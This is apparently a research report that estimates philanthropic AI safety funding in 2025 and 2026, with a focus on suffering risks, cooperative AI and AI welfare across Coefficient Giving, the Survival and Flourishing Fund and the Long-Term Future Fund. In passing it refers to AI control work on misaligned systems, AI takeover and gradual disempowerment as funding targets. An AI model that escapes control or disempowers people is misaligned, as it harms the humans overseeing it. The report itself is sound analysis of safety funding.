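The OpenAI Foundation could change the field most. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and it later promised to invest at least $1 billion across its programmes during 2026. It had previously been a small donor, giving about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

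Only part of the new money counts towards the AI safety total, because AI resilience covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's guess at the year-end total and is probably the least certain of the large figures.

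The Astralis Foundation, based in the UK with a sister foundation in Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Some of this work is about cooperation between countries, which a keyword search could easily confuse with cooperative AI research.

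Astralis said in August 2026 that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants. The different wording suggests that some of the 2026 money may be donations Astralis has raised but not yet passed on. If so, the table's figure for Astralis is too high.

Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, mostly supports academic research. It awarded about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It funded another 21 projects, apparently in early 2026, but has not published the total amount. Three more calls for proposals closed between May and August 2026, including a joint call on multi-agent safety with the Cooperative AI Foundation. No winners had been announced for any of the three by 1 November. Schmidt Sciences' share of the joint call belongs in the middle count.

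JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee, but it publishes almost nothing about them. The fund says it has raised more than $30 million in total. It expects to give $40 million in 2026, which would require a good deal of new money unless the fundraising figure is out of date.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a panel of evaluators to advise several donors at once on which grants to make. It borrows this method from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but aims to be much quicker. The first round grew from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, so much of the money will probably go towards preventing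 AI takeover.

### What Trace adds

Manifund's *Trace* lists individual grants, whereas the Bulletin gives one total per funder. At its launch in August 2026, *Trace* listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders. By 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders. The increase includes old grants that Manifund had only just found, so it doesn't measure giving that autumn. The total also covers nearly two decades, so it can't be used as the denominator for a single year.

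Most of the data in Trace comes from funders' own lists, including those of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds, Longview and Macroscopic. Manifund also uses American tax filings, recipients' disclosures and an older website where Vipul Naik collected donation records. One source is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so not all the money in Trace is philanthropic.

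Where a funder doesn't report its grants, Manifund enters a rough annual estimate and marks it as one. Trace lists $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund over the fund's lifetime, but breaks down only 9% of that into actual grants. For 2026, Trace estimates $25 million for the fund and the Bulletin gives $40 million, although Manifund compiles both.

Trace can also divide funding by cause, but its labels may be too unreliable to measure funding for suffering risks or cooperative AI. AI assigns most of them, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. A few wrong labels hardly affect a total in the billions, but in a field where many grants are for a few thousand dollars, one mislabelled grant to a large organisation could outweigh the rest. Like keyword searches, automatic labels can also miss a charity's aim.

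The source list also omits the CLR Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation, two obvious places to look for grants in these fields. Some of their grants may still appear through recipients' disclosures. It is safer to search each funder's records for the known organisations, then use Trace to find donors that this search missed.

### How much of the money is about takeover?

Roughly half of the philanthropic money goes to AI safety as a whole, though the evidence supports anything from a third to two-thirds. No funder publishes this split, so an estimate has to start from what each one says it pays for.

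Biosecurity is the easiest part to remove because Coefficient Giving counts its biosecurity spending, $65 million in 2025, separately from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 7% for biosecurity is only about $2 million. Most of the biosecurity money left in the table is probably in the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 row.

Coefficient Giving's AI grants are harder to divide. Its September 2026 announcement names four large ones. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, receives $160 million. Redwood Research receives more than $70 million, partly for work on "AI control", which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Another $10 million goes to an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, and $68 million goes to Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. The first three are plausibly about takeover and make up 78% of the total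 for these four grants. But a funder tends to announce its most striking grants, and the others include training courses and security work that also help against misuse, so 70% seems a reasonable upper limit for takeover's share of the whole portfolio.

The lower limit of 40% could be stricter. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months in 2025 for technical research on understanding and controlling AI, about a tenth of what Manifund records for the funder that year. A 40% limit therefore already assumes that many grants outside the call have the same purpose.

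The percentages for the other funders are judgements based on their stated priorities. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, so its share is low. The safety of AI models is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's four areas, and Astralis leans towards governance. The upper limit for the Survival and Flourishing Fund assumes that all its AI money is takeover-focused.

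| Funder | Assumed takeover share | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 40–70% | 164–286 | 400–700 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 10–40% | 0 | 25–100 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 40–70% | 24–42 | 80–140 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 0–20% | 0–6 | 0–20 |
| Astralis Foundation | 20–50% | No figure | 20–50 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 50–86% | 18–30 | 32–55 |
| The seven smaller funders | 40–70% | 13–23 | 55–97 |
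| **Total, rounded** | | **220–390** | **610–1,160** |

The middle of the range is about $300 million for 2025 and $900 million for 2026. These figures depend mostly on Coefficient Giving. Changing its share by ten percentage points changes the 2026 figure by $100 million, which is as much as Macroscopic's budget for the year.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from general support grants. A grant to a group that studies both scheming and biological misuse may have no stated purpose beyond supporting the group. Counting only grants that explicitly mention loss of control would give a total near or below the bottom of the range. Someone who thinks these donors care about AI mainly because of takeover would also include most training and policy work, and could reasonably reach a total above the range.

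## What has Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, given?

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but searches of its public records found only three grants for work on suffering risks, cooperative AI or AI welfare. It made them between 2019 and 2021, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, and they total $1.45 million. The searches found no such grants for 2025 or 2026, but the records have large gaps, particularly for 2026, so it may have made some in those years.

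### The two funds

According to Manifund, the public grant lists of the funder's two relevant funds stood as follows on 15 October 2026.

| Fund | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI | 189 grants, $324.3 million | 75 grants, $240.6 million |
| GCR Opportunities | 43 grants, $85.0 million | 13 grants, $46.3 million |
| **Total** | **232 grants, $409.3 million** | **88 grants, $286.9 million** |

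Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the second fund as supporting work that falls outside the funder's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. It pays for academic research, career support, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. It focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, and a fellowship on global risks may well cover both, so dividing the fund's grants by subject would take a lot of guesswork. The funder's listed AI total for 2025 is therefore between $324.3 million and $409.3 million.

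A search for s-risk grants needs to include the second fund, though, because the AI grants alone leave out the funder's one known grant to a suffering-focused organisation. That grant came from the funder's programme for building the field of global catastrophic risks, whose director now runs GCR Opportunities.

### Three grants in seven years

That grant went to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that was then the parent of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* records $1 million over two years. The other two grants paid for a single project on AI consciousness and "moral patienthood", or whether a being's interests matter morally for its own sake. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* covers one half, and Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project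 on Artificial Intelligence* covers the other, at a Montreal machine learning institute.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Smallest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Effective Altruism Foundation | $1,000,000 | Some research and general operations | Narrow |
| September 2021 | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood | Wide |
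| November 2021 | Mila | $237,931 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood | Wide |

The narrow count for all years is $1,000,000. The middle count is the same because no cooperative AI grants turned up, and the wide count is $1,448,483. Together, the three grants equal about 0.35% of what the two funds awarded in 2025 alone.

Even the narrow count includes the 2019 grant only because of the recipient's values. Open Philanthropy itself classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so a count based only on the funder's motive would be zero in every year.

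The searches covered CLR, the Effective Altruism Foundation, cooperative and multi-agent AI, and digital minds. They used grant pages indexed by web search engines, not the complete live database. They did not cover the Center for Reducing Suffering, another s-risk charity, so the lack of a grant to it here is not evidence that it received none.

An older page from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors. This fits the 2019 grant, because CLR did not become an independent charity until the end of 2021. CLR's current list of funders includes Coefficient Giving, which could refer to the same grant under the funder's new name or to a later grant with no public entry.

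A list of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy displayed in November 2025 is a rough check on the searches. None of the grant titles mentions suffering risks, cooperative AI or digital minds. The 24 grants with a stated amount total $27.9 million, or about 9% of the AI fund's 2025 total if all 24 were made that year.

But a grant can be relevant even if its title doesn't show it. Two of the 25 grants, for $775,000 and $59,400, support the InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies how robots and other AI systems can coordinate with people. Counting those as cooperative AI would raise the middle count for 2025 from zero to $834,400, about 0.2% of the two funds' total. The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't name Coefficient Giving among the backers of its $10 million multi-agent fund, one of the more obvious funds for a large funder to support.

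Some money may have reached the field through intermediaries. Open Philanthropy gave Longview Philanthropy about $16 million of general support in October 2024. There is no public basis for estimating how much of that helped Longview's work on digital minds, though a tenth would exceed all three grants in the table. The award also predates 2025. Open Philanthropy used to support the Long-Term Future Fund too, for instance through part of the $5.0 million in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)*.

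### Ambivalence about suffering-focused work

When Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant, it wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but that speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It was ambivalent about the Effective Altruism Foundation's work as a whole, although it liked some of the projects without reservation.

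The worry is presumably that someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness may doubt that humanity's survival is good, and that saying so carelessly could alarm the public or antagonise people who work to prevent extinction. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and other grantees in the same area to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

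The grant page mentions no formal condition, but the two organisations exchanged views on communication. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019) called cooperative communication one of the most cost-effective ways to help effective altruists who care about a flourishing future. Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff who had investigated the grant, wrote a counterpart in response, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, which asked people who write about human extinction to pay more attention to the concerns of the suffering-focused community. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several well-known philosophers endorsed his guidelines.

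The two sets of guidelines differed slightly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 pointed out that the foundation's guidelines encouraged authors to include some of the best arguments against their own positions and, where appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. Beckstead's guidelines encouraged authors to discuss the other side's practical concerns. The commenter thought the difference might be fair anyway.

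CLR reported in 2021 that, after talking to Open Philanthropy staff, it had extended its commitment to the guidelines beyond the grant period, until at least the end of 2022.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at CLR under its earlier name, links the $1 million grant to the two sets of guidelines, which were not yet public. He discusses them under a heading about censoring research and suppressing debate. Knutsson asked the foundation whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had indicated that a grant would be more likely or larger if the foundation wrote or distributed guidelines. On 4 November 2019, a foundation staff member replied that he couldn't share further information.

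That reply doesn't settle the question. Given the wording of the grant page, the two sides probably discussed communication while the grant was under consideration, but Knutsson's correspondence does not establish that the money depended on the guidelines. Even without such a condition, a grantee would have had reason to take the funder's preferences seriously, because $1 million over two years was a substantial sum for a small field.

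### Why there may be so little since

The funder's position on AI welfare has changed at least twice. In 2021 it paid for postdoctoral researchers and students in Montreal to study AI consciousness and classified that work under risks from advanced AI. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and would not enter new causes by default. It decided against funding research on the moral status of digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

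Good Ventures said that its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many causes, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...* thought the decision had cost the research organisation Rethink Priorities significant funding for digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term funding commitments.

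Good Ventures reversed its position around October 2025, and *Digital Minds in 2025* lists it as apparently open to such grants again. So for most of 2025, the funder's main donor would not fund a large part of the work in the wide count. This only partly explains the zero, because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed more than $200 million from other donors that year. It also doesn't explain the lack of grants for s-risks or cooperative AI, which were not among the areas publicly identified as losing funding because of the 2024 decision.

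A more mundane explanation may be grant size. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work on AI and biosecurity. Of all its GCR grants above $20 million, most date from 2026, and the average grant in the two funds rose from $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in 2026. An hour of staff time spent on a charity that could use only a few hundred thousand dollars moves comparatively little money.

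Small applicants can still seek funding through Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations that the funder launched in September 2026. Its grants start at $200,000. Staff automatically filter out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A project on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems would plausibly pass that filter, but one on whether today's chatbots have feelings might not.

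### Missing grants and moving totals

The public database leaves out much of the funder's giving in 2026. It does not include the $160 million grant to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, and by 1 November Manifund also could not find the Redwood Research grant or the $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute. The three grants total at least $240 million, compared with the $286.9 million that the database did list for the year.

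Adding up these grants is not straightforward. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Resolution also plans to pass a small part of the base on to other alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure, so some of the money could later appear in a second set of records.

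A headline on an article by Stan puts the Redwood grant at $36 million, about half the funder's figure, possibly because the grant covers two years and $36 million is the amount for one. Counting only Resolution's base and one year of Redwood's money would add about $153 million to the database total instead of $240 million.

For 2025, the funder reports $351 million, which is $26.7 million more than the AI fund's listed total. This gap is smaller but harder to interpret, because it could come from unlisted grants or from GCR Opportunities' fieldbuilding grants.

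Figures for past years also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for GCR Opportunities fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Late entries can only raise a total, so Manifund infers that the funder also moves grants to other dates or categories. Over the next two weeks, the fund's 2026 list grew from 12 grants to 13, and its total rose by $1.2 million. The $12 million fall in the 2025 total is about eight times the combined value of the s-risk and AI welfare grants the searches found, so anyone citing these totals should say when they checked them.

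### How the missing grants change the share

On the grants found, Coefficient Giving's share is 0% under all three counts in both years. Adding Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute keeps it at 0%, because none of them belongs in the numerator. The missing grants make more difference when the numerator is above zero. The table below shows this with two hypothetical amounts, a single $1 million s-risk grant from Coefficient Giving in 2026 and $10 million for s-risk work from all funders together. The field total is the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, adjusted for each version of Coefficient Giving's figure.

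| Figure used for Coefficient Giving in 2026 | $1 million as a share of its giving | $10 million as a share of the field's |
|---|---|---|
| Public database ($286.9 million) | 0.35% | 0.88% |
| Database plus the three missing grants ($526.9 million) | 0.19% | 0.73% |
| The funder's plan ($1 billion) | 0.10% | 0.54% |

Using the database instead of the funder's plan would therefore make the field's share look about 60% larger. The plan is still the better choice for 2026, but it hardly matters which we use for 2025. A $1 million grant that year would be 0.31% of the AI fund's listed total, 0.28% of the funder's own $351 million, and 0.24% of the two funds combined.

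Coefficient Giving could also have made grants for suffering risks and cooperative AI that the database doesn't list. To reach 1% of its giving, these would have to total about $4.1 million in 2025, which is two or three grants of average size, or $10 million in 2026. The database is unlikely to be missing that much for 2025, because the funder has had most of a year to publish its grants. It could well be missing that much for 2026, since it lists less than a third of what the funder expects to commit.

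## How much comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full grant list shows $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2025 and $362,000 in 2026. CLR is the only recipient in either year whose mission is clearly to reduce suffering risks (s-risks), so a narrow count includes only these two grants. They come to just under 0.6% of the fund's total in both years. Adding cooperative AI and AI welfare raises the share to between 1% and 6%, depending largely on how one classifies a single research group in Prague. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only $1.2 million to all causes in 2025. How much of that went to s-risks is unknown, but even the whole sum would barely change the share of AI safety funding that goes to them.

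Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, supplied $155,000 of CLR's 2026 grant. He therefore funded s-risk work that year, although searches found no s-risk grant from Coefficient Giving itself.

### From evaluators' curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, called recommenders, used it to advise Jaan Tallinn. For each application, a recommender draws a curve (a marginal utility function) showing how much good the next dollar would do after the organisation has received a given amount. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much each recommender's judgement influences where his money goes. A program then simulates the spending. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing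 Lightcone Commons* that the basic step, which Lightcone Commons also uses, is for participants to take turns giving to whatever they value most at that point.

Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to charity A does 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For charity B, the value starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. If the recommender controls $150,000, the first $80,000 goes to A, because each of those dollars does more good there than the first dollar would at B. After that, another dollar would do 6 units of good at either charity. The program splits the remaining $70,000 to keep those values equal, giving $20,000 to A and $50,000 to B. A receives $100,000 in total, and the next dollar would do 5 units of good at either charity.

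If someone else had already given A $100,000, this recommender would have started with B. So a small grant doesn't necessarily mean the recommender has a low opinion of the charity. The recommender's money may have run out on other grants, or other donors may have already funded the charity.

Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The fund says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, even if others aren't.

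### What the published amounts include

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes urgent early grants, called speculation grants, and deducts them from its later recommendations. They hardly affect the total. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million and expected to distribute $34.92 million. About 40 people can approve speculation grants, from a combined budget of about $20 million, according to Manifund. CLR is one of six entries out of 88 with no speculation grant listed, so its figure needs no correction.

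Matching pledges make a bigger difference. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some of their money as a promise to match outside donations, which gives them a boost in the S-Process. They choose the matching rate and a deadline. The amount published for the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, is the most it could receive. It chose a rate of 25 cents per dollar, so it has to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

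Matching pledges make up $9.71 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%. None of CLR's $200,000 depends on matching. If no organisation had raised enough to claim any of the pledged money, the round would have shrunk to $24.62 million and CLR's share would have risen from 0.58% to 0.81%. That is an extreme case, but CLR's share of the money paid is probably a little higher than its share of the money recommended.

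### CLR's grants since 2021

CLR used to receive much more from this fund. The table compares CLR's grants with the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025 and 2026, with the recommended totals.

| Round | CLR's grant | Share of the round | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $1,218,000 | 12.7% of $9.61 million | 6.3% of $19.37 million |
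| First half of 2023 | $1,327,000 | 6.3% of $21.00 million | 3.1% of $42.29 million |
| 2025 | $200,000 | 0.58% of $34.33 million | Same |
| 2026 main round | $362,000 | 0.57% of $63.13 million | Same so far |

The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time with different recommenders but also had Tallinn as its largest funder. Without that money, the total is $32.67 million and CLR's share is 4.1%.

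CLR received nothing in the other rounds, including all of 2022 and 2024. It may not have applied every time, or a grant of more than $1 million may have covered more than one year. CLR's share averages about 1.5% from 2021 to 2026, but 2025 and 2026 were a low point for the fund's s-risk funding.

More competition is part of the explanation. Mowshowitz (2025) recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that worthy applications were hard to find as a recommender in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the round could fully support. The late 2021 round had 17 recipients and the 2025 round had 88 grants. But CLR's grant also shrank relative to the others, from about twice the round's average in 2021 to about half in 2025. Either the recommenders saw less value in giving CLR more money, or CLR asked for less.

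Tallinn and Moskovitz gave CLR similar shares of their funding in 2026. Tallinn gave $207,000, or 0.61% of his $34.10 million, and Moskovitz gave $155,000, or 0.53% of his $29.03 million. They differed far more on some other groups, such as the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress and got $1,305,000 from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz.

Small changes to the 2026 total barely affect CLR's share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in association with the main round, and CLR's share of that is still 0.57%. Three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, could add between $6 million and $12 million. If none of that went to s-risks, the share for the year would drop to about 0.5%.

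### Sorting the 2025 and 2026 rounds

The stated purpose of nearly every grant in the list is "General support", so the only way to classify a grant is by what the recipient does. This works well for CLR but less well for organisations that spend part of their time on cooperation or AI welfare, because outsiders can't tell how much of the grant pays for that part. The table lists every grant in the two rounds that could reasonably be included in one of the three counts. The amounts include matching pledges.

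| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 | Smallest count that could include it | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | $362,000 | Narrow | Good |
| Modeling Cooperation | $66,000 | $108,000 | Middle | Good |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $706,000 | $1,580,000 | Middle | Partial |
| Toronto and Michigan language labs | $101,000 | None | Middle | Partial |
| Softmax | None | $90,000 | Middle | Partial |
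| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | None | $225,000 | Middle | Unclear |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $83,000 | $457,000 | Wide | Fairly good |
| Rethink Priorities' worldview team | $166,000 | None | Wide | Partial |
| Forethought Research | $103,000 | None | Wide | Partial |
| Reciprocal Research | None | $719,000 | Wide | Unclear |

Modeling Cooperation is the easiest borderline case to count as cooperative AI, because it models competition and cooperation among the organisations developing AI, and the field includes the institutions that use AI systems as well as the systems themselves. It is also the fund's most regular recipient in this area, with six grants since 2019 totalling $464,000.

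Alignment of Complex Systems, the Prague group, is the hardest to classify. It studies what happens when many people and AI systems interact, which sounds like cooperative AI. But it is probably best known for work on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems bit by bit, without a sudden seizure of power, and that is closer to the usual worry about losing control. Its grants are so large that the choice of whether to count it as cooperative AI changes the 2025 middle count by two percentage points.

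The Toronto and Michigan grant supports two university labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) identifies them as the labs of Zhijing Jin and Rada Mihalcea. Jin's Canadian project applies game theory to groups of AI agents, but both labs also do a good deal of language model research unrelated to cooperation. Softmax studies how groups of AI agents learn to act together, though its larger aim is alignment. The Conflict Superintelligence Institute is in the table mainly because of its name, which is weak grounds for including it.

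Compassion in Machine Learning, now called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, tries to make language models care more about animals and other beings that may be sentient. It doesn't fit neatly under AI welfare, because it deals more with how AI systems treat others than with how people should treat AI systems. However, many s-risk researchers fear something close to a powerful system that is indifferent to digital minds, so some people might include the group in the narrow count. Including it would more than double that count for 2026, to $819,000, or 1.3%.

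Rethink Priorities' worldview team compares the importance of different causes and kinds of mind, and AI consciousness is only one of its subjects. Forethought Research has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, which is relevant to malevolent actors, but it also works on many other questions about advanced AI. Reciprocal Research appears to work on AI consciousness. If so, its $719,000 grant is the largest for AI welfare in either round.

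The lower figures below include only the grants with a good or fairly good fit. The upper figures include everything in the table above.

| Count | 2025 | Share | 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $200,000 | 0.58% | $362,000 | 0.57% |
| Middle, lower | $266,000 | 0.77% | $470,000 | 0.74% |
| Middle, upper | $1,073,000 | 3.1% | $2,365,000 | 3.7% |
| Wide, lower | $349,000 | 1.0% | $927,000 | 1.5% |
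| Wide, upper | $1,425,000 | 4.2% | $3,541,000 | 5.6% |

The upper figures are too high as estimates because they count all general support for groups that also do many other things. A reasonable middle count includes half of the Prague group's money and none of the other partial or unclear cases, which gives 1.8% for 2025 and 2.0% for 2026.

Even the upper figures leave out groups that work on cooperation between governments. The Oxford China Policy Lab received $1.6 million in 2026, and adding it would raise the upper middle count from 3.7% to 6.3%. But diplomacy about AI and research on bargaining between AI agents draw on different people and skills, so combining them would make the figure less useful.

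The published count by cause area puts 86% of the 2025 round, or about $29.5 million, in AI, but doesn't break that amount down further. CLR's grant is 0.7% of it, and the 2025 grants in the table total 4.8% if all of them were counted as AI. At least 95% of the round's AI money therefore went to other work, such as AI policy, forecasting, evaluations and alignment research.

### Who chose these grants

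The fund's 2025 announcement shows which recommenders chose each grant. The round had six recommenders in its Main Track and three each in its Freedom and Fairness Tracks. It also had a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that used the average of everyone's curves.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $0 | $83,000 | $117,000 |
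| Modeling Cooperation | $0 | $66,000 | $0 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $0 | $83,000 | $0 |
| Rethink Priorities' worldview team | $0 | $166,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$17,000** | **$1,087,000** | **$117,000** |

The Freedom Track supplied 89% of these five groups' money, although it accounted for only 41% of the round. The Fairness Track gave them nothing. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes the Freedom Track in the 2026 round as a search for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and strengthen human freedom, a theme that doesn't obviously explain its large share. Recommenders in 2025 often crossed the boundaries between tracks, so the result more likely reflects the preferences of three people: Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and an anonymous recommender.

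That makes the share unstable. The fund's recommenders change regularly, and CLR could easily get little or nothing in a round where none of them cares about s-risks. It could also get a large grant if one does, as it did in 2021 and 2023.

CLR did unusually well with the simulated participant, receiving 3.3% of the participant's $3.58 million. Several recommenders may have valued CLR moderately, or one may have valued it highly enough to raise the average. In the first case, a system that favors organizations one person is excited about would have put CLR at a disadvantage.

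Mowshowitz says that even after putting in far more than the required hours, a recommender could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." A recommender who knows little about s-risks might reasonably stick to more familiar areas, and the 0.58% therefore shouldn't be read as a careful judgment of s-risk work.

Tallinn himself also prioritizes other problems. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, says the risk of human extinction from AI is Tallinn's top priority. Tallinn's examples include speed limits on training, global off switches, and moral values that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. The last idea could conceivably reduce s-risks too, but the others aren't obviously about suffering or conflict between AI systems. Recommenders may support work outside his priorities, and CLR's grants show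 that they sometimes do.

A larger budget would probably not have raised CLR's share. After the 2025 round, the fund simulated having another $5 million or $15 million, and CLR is not among the organisations it listed as good places for further money. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list leaves out increases that are below both $100,000 and 10% of the organisation's request. At its existing share, CLR would have gained only $87,000 from the extra $15 million. In the 2026 round, which is a better test, the total grew by 84% and CLR's grant by 81%.

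### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was always much smaller. After 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Small grants to individuals are a natural way to fund an unusual subject, so some of these probably went to s-risk and cooperative AI research.

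The amount that went to s-risks is unknown, which doesn't mean it was zero. Finding a total would require reading every entry in the public database and judging from its description whether it concerns s-risks. Many of the difficulties with the larger fund would come up here too.

The fund is too small for its s-risk grants to change the overall picture much. It gave $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. If all of it had gone to s-risks, that would have added about 0.2 percentage points to their share of the $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. The $4 million that Manifund expects from the fund and its successor together for 2026 would also make little difference. But the sums are not trivial compared with other s-risk grants. Two average grants in 2025 would have come to $120,000, more than half of what CLR got from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

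McAleese estimated that the fund made $4.3 million in AI grants in 2023, assuming that AI made up about two-thirds of its giving. That implies a total of around $6.5 million. On that basis, the fund's giving fell by about four-fifths over the next two years.

Much of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from the other large funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about half in the years that McAleese studied. Tallinn gave another $2.78 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund: $675,000 and $1,417,000 in the two rounds of 2021, and $692,000 in late 2023. The 2021 grants made up 11% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed that year, and the second 2021 grant was larger than CLR's.

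Any s-risk grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in those years were partly Open Philanthropy's money, even though Open Philanthropy's records would show only general support for the fund. Adding the funders' totals for those years also counts some dollars twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2025 or 2026, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 need no correction for money passing between these two funds.

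### Closure and successor

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with around $2.8 million left, more than twice what it gave away in 2025, so a lack of money was at most part of the reason. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of its managers explains that the managers were mostly part-time and had other work that seemed more valuable. Other funders had also begun making many grants in areas where the fund had once been nearly the only funder.

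Many of the grants that most excited the manager also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. Independent researchers are important in a field as small as s-risks, and losing a funder willing to support them could hurt them more than one would expect from the fund's small budget. The CLR Fund also supports individuals, but on a very small scale.

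The managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons has since chosen the grants for that round and published a report on them. A search of the old fund's database for 2026 could therefore miss much of the money its donors gave.

The rest helps start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a seed grant of about $1 million. It will mostly support new projects in technical AI safety and AI governance, with grants typically below $150,000. Research on cooperation between AI agents could plausibly qualify as technical safety. Lundin expects digital sentience to receive only a small minority of grants and doesn't mention s-risks by name. The old fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, although it too had come to focus mostly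 on AI risk.

Donors can't assume that the new fund will make similar choices. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) treats it as a new organisation with a different team, and says that Giving What We Can's earlier evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund can't be used to decide whether to rely on the new fund.

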